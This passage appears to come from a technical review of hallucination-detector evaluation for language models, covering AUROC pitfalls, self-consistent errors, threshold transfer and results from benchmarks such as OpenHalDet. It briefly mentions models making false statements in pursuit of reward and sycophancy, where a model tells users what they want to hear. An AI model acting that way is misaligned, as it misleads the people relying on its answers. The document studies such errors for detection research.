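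On inducing prompts, the most informative comparison is between responses that accept the false premise and responses that correct it. Suppose a model accepts the premise on 80 of 100 false-premise prompts and corrects it on the other 20, and a detector gives all 100 responses a score of 0.9. The detector catches every hallucination but also flags every correction, and its AUROC within the set is 0.5 because every hallucination ties with every correction. Its score depends on the type of prompt rather than on whether the response is a hallucination. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends comparing every detector with naive classifiers built on features of the dataset. Such classifiers would perform as well as this detector.

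Hedged false answers, such as "I'm not certain, but I think it came out in 2018", are harder to classify. Alansari and Luqman class such a response as an error and not a hallucination, because the model does not present the date as fact. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) also reserve the word "hallucination" for confident errors, since the reader of a hedged answer is at least warned. But the date is still false, so a detector of falsehood is right to give the answer a high score. If a set contains many hedged answers, the evaluator should report the results with and without them.

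### Falsehood, uncertainty and risk

Not every detector is meant to find false statements. Some measure how uncertain the model is, and others estimate, before there is any response, how likely the prompt is to produce a hallucination. The same response can call for different scores:

| The model's answers when sampled ten times | Falsehood of the response | Uncertainty of the model | Risk before the response |
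|---|---|---|---|
| "China" every time, which is false | High | Low | High |
| Eight different years, and the response happens to give the right one | Low | High | High |
| "Jefferson" every time, which is correct | Low | Low | Low |
| "I don't know" every time | Low | Depends on the measure | Low |

In the first two rows, an uncertainty measure can work as intended and still disagree with the test's label for the response.

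A risk score needs a different test because it applies to the whole prompt rather than to a single response. If a model answers the iPhone 9 question falsely in eight of ten samples and corrects the question in the other two, the right risk score is 0.8 whichever response the user gets. The score therefore can't separate the false responses from the corrections. A fair test would take many prompts with scores near 0.8 and check whether the model hallucinates on about 80% of them. Farquhar and colleagues include a detector based on this idea among their baselines, a classifier trained on the model's activations to predict whether the model will answer a question correctly.

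Semantic entropy also gives one score per question. Farquhar and colleagues describe it as a measure of when an input is likely to cause arbitrary answers, so it measures uncertainty. People use it as a risk score, and most studies test it as a detector of falsehood.

The last row of the table is a problem for many detectors in practice. Kim and colleagues tested seven that rely on uncertainty, using TriviaQA and SimpleQA questions with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They also asked each question in up to 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and sampling settings, to sort the errors:

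- An error is prompt-sensitive if at least one version of the question gets a correct answer.
- It is persistent if every version gets a confident false answer.
- The question belongs to an "expressed uncertainty" group if no version gets a correct answer and at least one gets an abstention or a hedge.

Kim and colleagues call the persistent errors confabulations, which is nearly the opposite of what Farquhar and colleagues mean by the word. The detectors' average score was highest for the uncertainty group (0.61), followed by persistent errors (0.54) and prompt-sensitive errors (0.43). Kim and colleagues conclude that these methods mostly detect expressed uncertainty, which they do not count as hallucination.

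The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because the groups consist of questions, while the detectors scored the response to the original wording. A model could answer the original question confidently and falsely but hedge on one paraphrase, which would put the question in the uncertainty group. A detector would still be right to give the original response a high score. The differences between detectors were also larger than the differences between groups.

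In the same experiment, when one of the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know", the persistent errors fell from 36% of the wrongly answered questions to 4%. The detectors missed 34% of the original persistent errors and 50% of those that remained. A prompt that encourages abstention can therefore make a detector look worse, just as dropping hedged answers can.

Scores computed from activations can also respond to something other than falsehood. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) tested three such scores on factual errors and on responses that were under-confident, irrelevant, incoherent or incomplete. Their performance varied by subject, and the AUROC for one of the flaws other than factual error was far below chance.

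### Are misconceptions a fault of the method or outside its scope?

Farquhar and colleagues limit their claim to arbitrary errors. They exclude learned misconceptions, false statements a model makes in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. They argue that these have different causes and need different remedies, so grouping them all as hallucinations is unhelpful. They also state that their method does not guarantee factuality.

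Other researchers make similar distinctions. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) attributes hallucinations to four causes: wrong internal knowledge, missing knowledge or weak reasoning, too much randomness, and unfaithful generation. According to the paper, uncertainty can often reveal all of these except wrong knowledge, which calls for retrieving documents or editing the model. Bang and colleagues do not count imitative falsehoods, or errors about facts that have changed since the model was trained, as hallucinations. On this view, low semantic entropy for "China" is correct, since the model is not uncertain.

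One argument against this is that many current works, as *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* notes, use "hallucination" to mean simply fluent text that is factually wrong. A reader of a paper on detecting hallucinations may reasonably expect the method to catch a myth, and a user who acts on the myth is no better off because it came from the training data. Kim and colleagues would add that confident errors are the most dangerous kind, because nothing in the response prompts the reader to check them. These are therefore the errors people most need a detector to catch.

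Both sides can be right, because they are judging different claims. A low score on a misconception does not refute a paper's claim that its score measures uncertainty. But it is a failure if a company uses that score as its only check on medical answers, whatever the paper said about scope. A test report should therefore state which claim it tests.

How much the restriction to arbitrary errors matters depends on how many errors fall outside it. Farquhar and colleagues argue that arbitrary errors are a principal category, because semantic entropy outperformed a trained baseline classifier that can in principle catch other errors too. But they trained the classifier on only 400 examples per dataset, so it may simply have been weak. Direct counts on other models are less favourable. Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, drew three answers to each question. When all three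 were wrong, at least two of Llama 3.1 8B's answers matched in 62% to 67% of cases. Two matching answers out of three are weak evidence that an error is consistent, but the result suggests that repeated errors make up more than a small share of the total.

### Confident errors on facts the model knows

A misconception is one way to get a confident error. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for another: confident errors on facts that the model had answered correctly before. They identified known facts with six matching answers, as in the later *HACK* experiments, then asked again after either the story about Bob or an introduction in the voice of a child with a school project. They measured certainty in three ways:

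- the probability of the first token of the answer,
- the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely first tokens,
- semantic entropy over ten samples, with low entropy meaning high certainty.

To decide what counted as certain, they chose the threshold T that made the fewest mistakes on equal numbers of hallucinated and correct answers:

mistakes(T) = hallucinated answers with certainty above T + correct answers with certainty below T

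If the threshold that best separates 1,000 correct answers from 1,000 hallucinated ones leaves 200 hallucinated answers above it, 20% of the hallucinations are high-certainty. Simhi and colleagues used equal numbers of each because correct answers are far more common. With the natural proportions, the best threshold was lower, so even more hallucinations counted as certain. Between 10% and 40% of the hallucinations were above the threshold.

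In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues repeated the analysis with 56 realistic prompts and found that 9% to 43% of the errors on known facts were made with high certainty. The table shows some of the averages.

| Certainty measure | Questions | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct | Gemma 2 9B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | TriviaQA | 17.6% | 22.4% | 24.8% |
| | Natural Questions | 39.6% | 28.7% | 28.7% |
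| Probability difference | TriviaQA | 18.1% | 21.8% | 22.9% |
| | Natural Questions | 42.1% | 27.2% | 29.0% |
| Semantic entropy | TriviaQA | 11.2% | 22.8% | 20.7% |
| | Natural Questions | 20.0% | 31.2% | 24.0% |

These percentages are shares of the errors, not of all answers. With realistic prompts, Mistral got about 5% of the known TriviaQA facts and 9% of the known Natural Questions facts wrong, so it made errors with a high first-token probability on very roughly 1% and 4% of the known facts, respectively.

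"High certainty" is also relative, since it means only that the answer's certainty was above the best threshold. The figures are therefore the miss rates of three uncertainty detectors at that threshold, and any imperfect detector will miss some hallucinations. The actual probabilities are better evidence of confidence. About 20% of the base Mistral model's hallucinations had a probability of at least 0.5, and about 20% of the instruction-trained version's had a probability of at least 0.9. For example, the instruction-trained model first named Scholastic as the publisher of *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, but after the child's introduction it answered "J.K. Rowling" with a probability of 0.99.

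Some of the supposed hallucinations are true, however. In one of the six examples in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, the question is who played the mother in *Lost in Space*, and the answer marked as a hallucination is Molly Parker, who played her in the 2018 remake. Another question asks what measures the number of different species in an area. The reference answer is "biodiversity", but the answer marked as a hallucination, "species richness", is more exact. Models tend to give true answers with high certainty, so these labelling errors inflate the high-certainty group more than the rest. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues compared 40 randomly chosen hallucinations with the references and found only one that was essentially correct, but such a comparison can miss a true answer that differs completely from the reference.

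They also checked whether the high-certainty errors were just noise. For Mistral on Natural Questions, with certainty measured by probability, the Jaccard similarity between the high-certainty errors under two prompts averaged 0.41, compared with 0.14 for random groups of hallucinations of the same size, so the errors are clearly not random. But correct answers marked wrong because of a bad reference answer would also recur across prompts, so this check does not settle whether the labels are right.

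If most of the errors are real, they weaken the defence that confident errors are outside the scope of semantic entropy. The models had answered these questions correctly, so bad training data is an unlikely cause. Farquhar and colleagues define an arbitrary answer as one that is sensitive to irrelevant details, such as the random seed. A child's introduction is an irrelevant detail and it changed the answer, so the error arguably fits their definition. Semantic entropy misses it because the method varies only the seed, not the prompt. Farquhar and colleagues suggest extending the method by rephrasing the input.

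Methods for reducing hallucinations had trouble with the same errors. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues tested three methods that withhold an answer when the model seems uncertain. Each used a different measure of uncertainty: the variety of the sampled answers, predictive entropy (the average negative log-probability of the samples), or first-token probability. All three let through a substantial share of the hallucinations, and the one based on variety was the worst.

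For *HACK*, they defined a score for how well a method handles high-certainty errors:

CM-Score = high-certainty errors that the method corrects or withholds / all high-certainty errors

CM stands for certainty misalignment. A stricter version counts only errors for which all three measures show high certainty, and a looser version counts errors for which at least one does. Prompts that tell the model to reflect on its answer scored lowest, and methods based on uncertainty scored next lowest. Probes scored higher and did about as well on these errors as on hallucinations in general. Raising the share of high-certainty errors in a probe's training examples to 65% improved its score further.

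The uncertainty methods score low partly because Simhi and colleagues selected errors that the model made with high certainty. The probe results are more informative and suggest that the activations contain some sign of the error even when the output probabilities do not.

### Why an AUROC can fall below 0.5

A detector that measures disagreement among samples may do worse than chance on repeated errors. Discrete semantic entropy gives such an error its minimum score, 0, so the error ties with correct responses that also score 0 and ranks below the rest. AUROC counts a tie as half, so the AUROC for repeated errors is half the share of correct responses that score 0. If the samples agree for seven of ten correct responses but not for the other three, the AUROC is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35.

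In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. For each question, they took one response at a temperature of 0 and 15 samples at 0.5. An error counted as self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning, and otherwise as inconsistent. They then made a separate test set for each kind of error, with equal numbers of errors and correct responses. The table gives the range of AUROCs over four models and both question sets.

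| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

Semantic entropy had an AUROC below 0.5 in six of the eight cases. Reversing the score would not solve the problem. On SciQ with the Mistral model, it would raise the AUROC for self-consistent errors from 0.36 to 0.64 but lower it for inconsistent ones from 0.82 to 0.18.

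Darshan and colleagues found almost the same pattern with their three samples per question. A score based on disagreement had AUROCs of 0.34 to 0.55 on repeated errors and 0.80 to 0.96 on varying ones. They warn that this is partly circular, because they used agreement both to sort the errors and to score them. With two other measures of how much the responses differed, the gap shrank from 0.35–0.46 to 0.08–0.29, though these measures still compare the same three responses. Their strictest test used diffusion language models. A detector that used only the steps by which the model built a single response still did worse on repeated errors in all six comparisons, and four of the differences were statistically significant. Its AUROC on repeated errors was 0.60 to 0.79, which is better than chance.

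The AUROC for a whole set is a weighted average of the two kinds:

overall AUROC = r × AUROC on repeated errors + (1 − r) × AUROC on varying errors

where r is the share of errors that are repeated. For the diffusion model LLaDA on TriviaQA, r was 0.774 and the AUROCs were 0.506 and 0.963. The formula gives 0.61, which is what Darshan and colleagues report for the whole set. Another diffusion model, Dream, had AUROCs of 0.511 and 0.881 on the same dataset, no better on average. But only 30% of its errors were repeated, so its overall AUROC comes to 0.77. The detector did not work better on Dream's errors. Dream just made fewer of the kind that it misses.

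The same arithmetic applies to sets of prompts that induce hallucinations. If a detector has an AUROC of 0.5 on repeated errors and 0.9 on varying ones, its overall AUROC will be 0.78 on a trivia set where 30% of the errors are repeated and 0.54 on a set of misconceptions where 90% are. An evaluator who has several samples per prompt can calculate r, the share of errors that are repeated, and report both AUROCs.

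The share of errors that are self-consistent may also rise as models improve. Tan and colleagues counted errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones or slightly more. Different models seldom make the same self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore passed each response through a second model, trained another probe on that model's activations and combined the two probes' scores, which improved detection of self-consistent errors in every case.

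### Sets with almost no correct responses

An inducing set can work so well that all or nearly all responses are hallucinations. The AUROC is then either undefined because there are no correct responses, as with the census questions in DefAn, or calculated from only a few correct responses. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, reports results near both extremes, with 186 hallucinations among 200 responses in its scientific domain and only 5 among 200 in its commonsense domain.

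A very high score for one of the 14 correct scientific responses can lower the AUROC by 0.07. For a measured AUROC of 0.75 on this set, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.64 to 0.86. With 100 hallucinations and 100 correct responses, the interval would be 0.68 to 0.82. With 5 hallucinations and 195 correct responses, it would be about 0.50 to 1.

Precision and F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, are easy to misread on such sets. Flagging every response in the scientific domain would give a precision of 93%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.96. Doing the same in the commonsense domain would give an F1 of 0.05. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) describes a detector that flags 56.9% of wrong answers and 29.7% of correct ones. Its precision is 85.2%, but wrong answers outnumber correct ones three to one in that test, so flagging everything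 would give 75%.

The true positive rate is the better measure here, but it requires a threshold, which has to come from another set.

### Carrying a threshold from one set to another

The evaluator can choose the threshold on verifiable questions, where correct and hallucinated responses are both plentiful, and use the same threshold for the inducing and control prompts. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) describes a suitable rule, which uses responses set aside for choosing the threshold. Of the thresholds that keep the false positive rate at or below a chosen limit, it selects the one with the highest true positive rate.

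Suppose, with invented numbers, that we have 600 responses to verifiable questions, 400 correct and 200 hallucinated. The evaluator allows a false positive rate of 10%, so each detector's threshold is the lowest that flags at most 40 correct responses. The target model then answers 200 false-premise prompts and 200 matching control prompts. It accepts the false premise 150 times, corrects it 30 times and abstains 20 times. It answers 180 of the control prompts correctly. The table compares four detectors, each described by what its score depends on.

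| The score depends on | Hallucinations flagged, verifiable questions | Bait-taking responses flagged | Corrections flagged | Correct control responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among samples | 130 of 200 (65%) | 45 of 150 (30%) | 3 of 30 (10%) | 18 of 180 (10%) |
| Topic and wording of the prompt | 110 of 200 (55%) | 141 of 150 (94%) | 27 of 30 (90%) | 162 of 180 (90%) |
| Presence of a false premise | 100 of 200 (50%) | 144 of 150 (96%) | 27 of 30 (90%) | 18 of 180 (10%) |
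| Truth of the response | 120 of 200 (60%) | 105 of 150 (70%) | 3 of 30 (10%) | 18 of 180 (10%) |

The disagreement detector is the best on verifiable questions but misses 105 of the 150 hallucinations on the inducing prompts. The two detectors that respond to the prompt catch nearly all of them. One of these relies on topic and wording, which the control prompts reveal because it flags them too. The other recognises false premises, and because the controls have none, its weakness shows up instead in its false alarms on the corrections. It could still be useful as a risk score, for instance to make a product look up the facts before answering. Only the last detector meets the criteria in the first table of this section, although it doesn't have the highest detection rate on either set.

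Thirty corrections are too few to estimate the false positive rate precisely. If a detector flags three of them, the true rate could be from about 2% to 27%, so the builder may need more prompts that the model sometimes gets right.

The threshold itself may not carry over well. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, tested this for 19 detectors. They chose thresholds on 500 questions to reach every target detection rate from 0% to 100%, then measured the actual rates on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The table shows the average difference between target and actual rates for Llama 3 8B, for each question set used to choose the threshold. GSM8K is a set of mathematical word problems.

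| Detector | Threshold from TriviaQA | From Natural Questions | From GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| Mean token log-probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| SAPLMA probe | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.142 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |

When the threshold was chosen on mathematics questions, the detection rate of P(True) on trivia was off by an average of 25.5 percentage points. Semantic entropy was one of only four detectors with a difference below 0.10 in every test, including those on GPT-4o-mini. None of these tests applied a threshold from ordinary questions to inducing prompts, where the differences could be larger. Bakman and colleagues found that a short instruction to be confident and avoid hesitation made several detectors worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones, especially detectors that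 use GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities. A threshold chosen without such an instruction may therefore be wrong for framed prompts.

HalluScan chooses thresholds that maximise F1, which depends on the base rate. When most responses are hallucinated, flagging nearly everything gives the best F1, and a threshold chosen this way had an F1 of only 0.06 on the commonsense domain. A threshold set by limiting the false positive rate does not depend on the base rate, because it uses only the correct responses.

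The control prompts show whether the threshold's false positive rate stays the same on prompts that resemble the inducing ones. If the detector flags 10% of correct responses to verifiable questions but 25% of correct responses to the controls, its scores are higher for such prompts in general, and this accounts for part of its detection rate on the inducing prompts. The evaluator can then choose a second threshold that flags 10% of correct control responses, and report the detection rate at both thresholds.

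## How detectors have performed on both kinds of set

*OpenHalDet* runs the same detectors on TriviaQA, whose quiz questions have verifiable answers, and on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. It uses no control prompts and does not apply a threshold chosen on one set to the other. But within each set, it evaluates every detector on the same responses and labels.

Li and colleagues had four models (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B) answer questions from all 17 datasets, and a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, answer questions from seven of them. For each question they stored one main response, five more sampled at a temperature of 1.0, the token probabilities and the activations. Each detector computed its scores from these data. They split each dataset into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, with the same share of hallucinations in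 each part.

### TriviaQA against TruthfulQA

The table shows AUROC for eight of the detectors. In self-evaluation, the model grades its own answer as correct or incorrect. SAPLMA, MIND and PRISM are probes trained on activations.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | Llama 3.3 70B, TriviaQA | Llama 3.3 70B, TruthfulQA | Qwen3 8B, TriviaQA | Qwen3 8B, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
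| SelfCheckGPT (contradiction version) | 0.920 | 0.666 | 0.720 | 0.628 | 0.836 | 0.666 |
| Stated confidence | 0.826 | 0.713 | 0.804 | 0.732 | 0.577 | 0.635 |
| Perplexity | 0.910 | 0.616 | 0.788 | 0.658 | 0.757 | 0.632 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.878 | 0.551 | 0.858 | 0.646 | 0.781 | 0.604 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.709 | 0.551 | 0.702 | 0.567 | 0.715 | 0.585 |
| SAPLMA | 0.917 | 0.769 | 0.871 | 0.811 | 0.854 | 0.857 |
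| MIND | 0.869 | 0.773 | 0.865 | 0.834 | 0.895 | 0.808 |
| PRISM | 0.913 | 0.759 | 0.865 | 0.711 | 0.877 | 0.811 |

Most detectors do much worse on TruthfulQA than on TriviaQA. On Llama 3.1 8B, the five detectors that Li and colleagues class as likelihood-based averaged 0.793 on TriviaQA and 0.546 on TruthfulQA. The gap is smaller on Llama 3.3 70B, where the same five averaged 0.772 and 0.618.

The detectors' ranking also changes. On Llama 3.1 8B, SelfCheckGPT ranks first on TriviaQA but sixth on TruthfulQA, and self-evaluation falls from sixth to thirteenth. Someone who chose a detector by its TriviaQA result could easily pick a poor one for questions about misconceptions.

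The full results have 17 rows, counting two versions of SelfCheckGPT, and cover five models, which gives 85 comparisons between TruthfulQA and TriviaQA. AUROC is lower on TruthfulQA in 74 of them. One of the 11 exceptions is SAPLMA on Qwen3 8B, which scores 0.857 on TruthfulQA and 0.854 on TriviaQA, a difference far too small to be meaningful with so few TruthfulQA responses in the test. Two more are for stated confidence on the Qwen models. The other eight are for HaloScope and ICR Probe, activation-based detectors that are mostly weak on both sets.

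Some of the published values look like copying or processing errors. HaloScope has the same AUROC for Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B on nine of the 17 datasets, including TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, which is implausible for two different models. On Qwen3 8B, perplexity and a detector called LN-Entropy have the same AUROC on 13 of the 17 datasets. LN-Entropy is supposed to average the negative log-likelihoods of the sampled answers, but when these are missing, the program uses the token probabilities of the main response instead. This ranks the responses in the same order as perplexity does, which produces the same AUROC.

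The weak results for semantic entropy may be partly due to Li and colleagues' implementation. They weight each sampled answer by its likelihood, which is a product over all its tokens, so long answers usually get very little weight. Suppose two sampled answers disagree and have log-likelihoods of −5 and −15. The first gets a weight of 1/(1 + e⁻¹⁰), or 0.99995, and semantic entropy is about 0.0005. The discrete version, which counts each answer equally, would give 0.69. *Semantic Entropy Probes* uses the discrete version partly to avoid such problems with answers of different lengths. Janiak and colleagues found that semantic entropy did better than perplexity on TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B and a judge's labels, but in *OpenHalDet* it does much worse than perplexity, 0.709 against 0.910.

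Detectors that need several sampled answers also take far longer to run. Li and colleagues timed detectors on four other datasets with Llama 3.2 3B. For up to 100 examples, SelfCheckGPT took 441 seconds, perplexity took 4.5, and SAPLMA, a trained probe, took 4.6. On TruthfulQA with the same model, SAPLMA had the highest AUROC of the three at 0.752, followed by SelfCheckGPT at 0.663 and perplexity at 0.558.

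### Probes trained on TruthfulQA itself

On Llama 3.1 8B, SAPLMA scores 0.148 lower on TruthfulQA than on TriviaQA, while perplexity scores 0.295 lower. The smaller drop doesn't establish that probes are robust to misconceptions, because Li and colleagues trained a separate SAPLMA probe for each dataset. The probe they tested on TruthfulQA had learned from labelled TruthfulQA responses by the same model, while perplexity had no such training. The result shows that activations contain something that separates true from false answers to these questions, at least when labelled examples of the same kind are available. A company whose users come up with a new kind of trick question would not have those examples. The probe may also have learned which topics the model gets wrong.

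The comparison is unfair to the probes in one respect, because they have fewer TruthfulQA responses to train on. For Llama 3.2 3B, the test parts contain 154 TruthfulQA responses and 1,964 TriviaQA responses. These are 20% of each set, so the training parts must contain about 460 and 5,900. Having less than a tenth as many training examples could explain some of SAPLMA's drop on TruthfulQA.

MIND and SEP (semantic entropy probe) have the same advantage as SAPLMA. MIND did not originally need truth labels, but Li and colleagues trained it on each dataset's labels so that they could use it on many tasks. They write in their overview that SEP learns from semantic entropy, as in the original method, but when they describe the program, they give the training target as 1 for a hallucinated response and 0 for a correct one. SEP's AUROC of 0.768 on TruthfulQA with Llama 3.1 8B is therefore a result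 for an ordinary truth probe, and is not evidence that a probe trained to predict semantic entropy can catch misconceptions.

### How much of the gap comes from TriviaQA

A detector can do worse on TruthfulQA than on TriviaQA either because TruthfulQA is hard or because TriviaQA is easy. Six other question-answering sets in *OpenHalDet* help separate these explanations: ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA, SQuAD, HotpotQA, CoQA and HaluEval-QA. The table gives the average AUROC of the five likelihood-based detectors.

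| Target model | TriviaQA | Six other question sets | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.805 | 0.696 | 0.545 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.793 | 0.688 | 0.546 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.752 | 0.648 | 0.610 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.774 | 0.630 | 0.633 |

On the Llama models, a little over 40% of the gap comes from TriviaQA being easier than the other sets, and the rest from TruthfulQA being harder. On Qwen3 8B, nearly three quarters comes from TriviaQA. On Qwen3 14B, these detectors do as well on TruthfulQA as on the six other sets, so the whole gap comes from TriviaQA. If HotpotQA had been the only verifiable-answer set, the detectors would have scored higher for this model on misconceptions (0.633) than on ordinary questions (0.573).

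The six sets are an imperfect test because some provide a passage to read or a list of options. But they show that comparing one set of each kind gives little evidence about the kinds in general.

TruthfulQA also differs from TriviaQA in ways unrelated to misconceptions. A TriviaQA answer is usually a name or a date, while a TruthfulQA answer is often a full sentence, in which most of the tokens that perplexity averages reflect wording rather than the fact. The judge also has a list of known false answers for TruthfulQA, in addition to the correct ones, but only correct answers for TriviaQA.

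*OpenHalDet* does not include Lin and colleagues' control questions, which would remove most of these differences because their topics and answers have nearly the same form. If perplexity also did badly on the controls, the form of the answers would be a likely cause of its poor results, but if it did well, the misconceptions would be a likely cause.

### Reversed scores

*OpenHalDet* reports no AUROC below 0.5, which is suspicious because many of the detectors are close to chance and some of the test sets are tiny. The programming set HumanEval has only 33 test responses for Llama 3.2 3B, so luck alone should put some weak detectors below 0.5.

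The paper says that the direction of a detector's raw score may differ between tasks, and that it applies the same "score-orientation rule" to all methods. When calculating confidence intervals, Li and colleagues first fix the direction on the full test set, using that rule. They do not define it, but the description and the results suggest that they reverse any score that would have an AUROC below 0.5. If A is the AUROC with the detector's intended direction, the table then shows:

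reported AUROC = max(A, 1 − A)

Self-evaluation's reported AUROC of 0.551 on TruthfulQA with Llama 3.1 8B could therefore correspond to an actual AUROC of either 0.551 or 0.449. If it is 0.449, the drop from TriviaQA is 0.429 instead of 0.327, and the model tends to be surer of its false answers than of its true ones. That could well happen on questions about misconceptions. When Tan and colleagues tested semantic entropy on errors that a model repeated every time, most of the AUROCs were below 0.5.

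Reversal also makes useless detectors look slightly useful, especially on small sets. If half of the 154 TruthfulQA responses were hallucinated, random scores would give AUROCs with a standard deviation of about 0.047, and the reported value would average 0.537 after reversal. On Llama 3.2 3B, four of the five likelihood-based detectors have reported values between 0.509 and 0.558, about what random scores would produce. On the 1,964 TriviaQA responses, the reported value for random scores would average about 0.51.

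Other studies report AUROCs below 0.5 without reversing the score. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.45 for P(True) with Mistral 7B on WinoBias, a test of gender bias. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports 0.30 for perplexity with Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, while *OpenHalDet* reports 0.910 for the same combination. These two figures are not directly comparable, because the 2025 study evaluates individual tokens instead of whole responses. Reversing the score would still have changed its 0.30 to 0.70 and made perplexity look like a fairly good detector.

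A product that receives both kinds of question has to use the same direction for both. An evaluator should therefore choose the direction before the test or on the training data, and keep it for every set.

### Training a probe on one set and testing it on another

In a transfer test, a researcher trains a probe on one set and tests it on another without retraining, which shows whether the probe has learned more than the peculiarities of its training set. For example, training SAPLMA on TriviaQA and then running it on TruthfulQA would test whether its TruthfulQA results depend on training with TruthfulQA responses.

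Orgad and colleagues ran such tests on four models from the Mistral and Llama families. They had first found that probes work best on the activations at the answer itself, such as the name Hartford in a response that begins "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford". On TriviaQA with the instruction-trained Mistral model, probes had an AUROC of 0.85 at the last token of the answer, 0.71 at the last token of the response, and 0.76 at the end of the question, before the model had written anything.

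Orgad and colleagues then trained probes on one dataset and tested them on others, using ten datasets in all. The probes worked on a new dataset only if it needed similar skills, such as recalling facts. Otherwise, they did no better than scores based on token probabilities, which require no training. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models encode several distinct notions of truth. The datasets include trivia, mathematics and film reviews, but no set of misconceptions or false premises.

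*Semantic Entropy Probes*, from the same year, compared probes trained to predict semantic entropy with probes trained on correctness labels, to find a training target that would transfer better. The, datasets were TriviaQA, SQuAD, the biomedical set BioASQ and an open version of Natural Questions. Neither type had a clear advantage on the kind of question it was trained on. On unfamiliar sets, AUROC was higher for the probes trained on semantic entropy, by an average of 0.02 to 0.11 depending on the model and answer length. One explanation in the paper is that a probe trained on correctness may learn which subjects the model is bad at, which does not help with new subjects.

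All four of those sets have verifiable answers. A probe that imitates semantic entropy will probably share its weakness of giving low scores to errors the model repeats every time. The probe's better transfer between question sets may therefore not extend to misconceptions.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) also found that linear probes mostly fail on new tasks, and gives a geometric reason. For a linear probe with weights w, the difference on a new set between the average scores of hallucinated and correct responses is:

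difference = w · d

where d is the difference between the average activations of the two groups. If w is at a right angle to d, this is zero and the AUROC will usually be near 0.5. If w · d is negative, the AUROC will usually be below 0.5. The paper found that the weights of probes trained on different tasks were nearly at right angles to each other.

One probe may still be able to cover several sets. Suppose that errors on trivia raise the first activation by 1, and errors on misconceptions raise the second by 1. A probe trained only on trivia has weights (1, 0), so errors raise its score by 1 on trivia and 0 on misconceptions. A probe trained on both can have weights (1, 1), so errors raise its score by 1 on each.

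*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports this pattern on Llama 3.3 70B. Its probes had AUROCs above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on, and they transferred well among five types of truth. Probes trained on sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, did not transfer to those five types. A probe trained on a form of lying that the paper calls "expectation-inverted" had an AUROC of about 0.28 on them, so it tended to rank falsehoods above truths. A single probe trained on all the domains did well on every one. This approach is useful when examples of every kind of error can be collected in advance, but the result does not show how the probe would do on a kind left out of training.

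Other tests have had mixed results. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* trained or tuned five detectors on RAGTruth, a set of responses based on supplied texts, with Llama 2 7B. Their AUROCs were 0.70 to 0.80 on RAGTruth but 0.48 to 0.55 on SQuAD. The RAGTruth scores were higher partly because the type of task predicts the label in that set. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* reported better results for probes trained on long factual texts. On TriviaQA, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.83 and a small neural network reached 0.92. However, the accuracy and AUROC figures are identical in every row of that paper's table, so at least one of the two columns is probably wrong.

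Of these studies, only *Steering When Necessary* (2025) tests transfer from misconceptions to trivia. It uses a classifier and a change to the activations to make a model's answers more truthful. With both derived from TruthfulQA, Llama 2 7B did better on multiple-choice versions of TriviaQA and Natural Questions than it did unaided. The paper concludes that the classifier and the change capture general features of truth. But it measured how well the model answered, not the classifier's AUROC, so the improvement could have come from the change to the activations even if the classifier was poor at finding errors.

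Transfer between models is easier to show than transfer between kinds of prompt. Obeso and colleagues trained probes on one model to detect invented names, dates and citations, then had them judge text that other models had written. AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the figure for the probe's own model. They take this to suggest that the probes respond mostly to features of factuality that the models share. But judging another model's text is a different task from judging a new kind of prompt. *CHORD* (2026) uses both TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, but it too tests transfer between models rather than from one set to the other.

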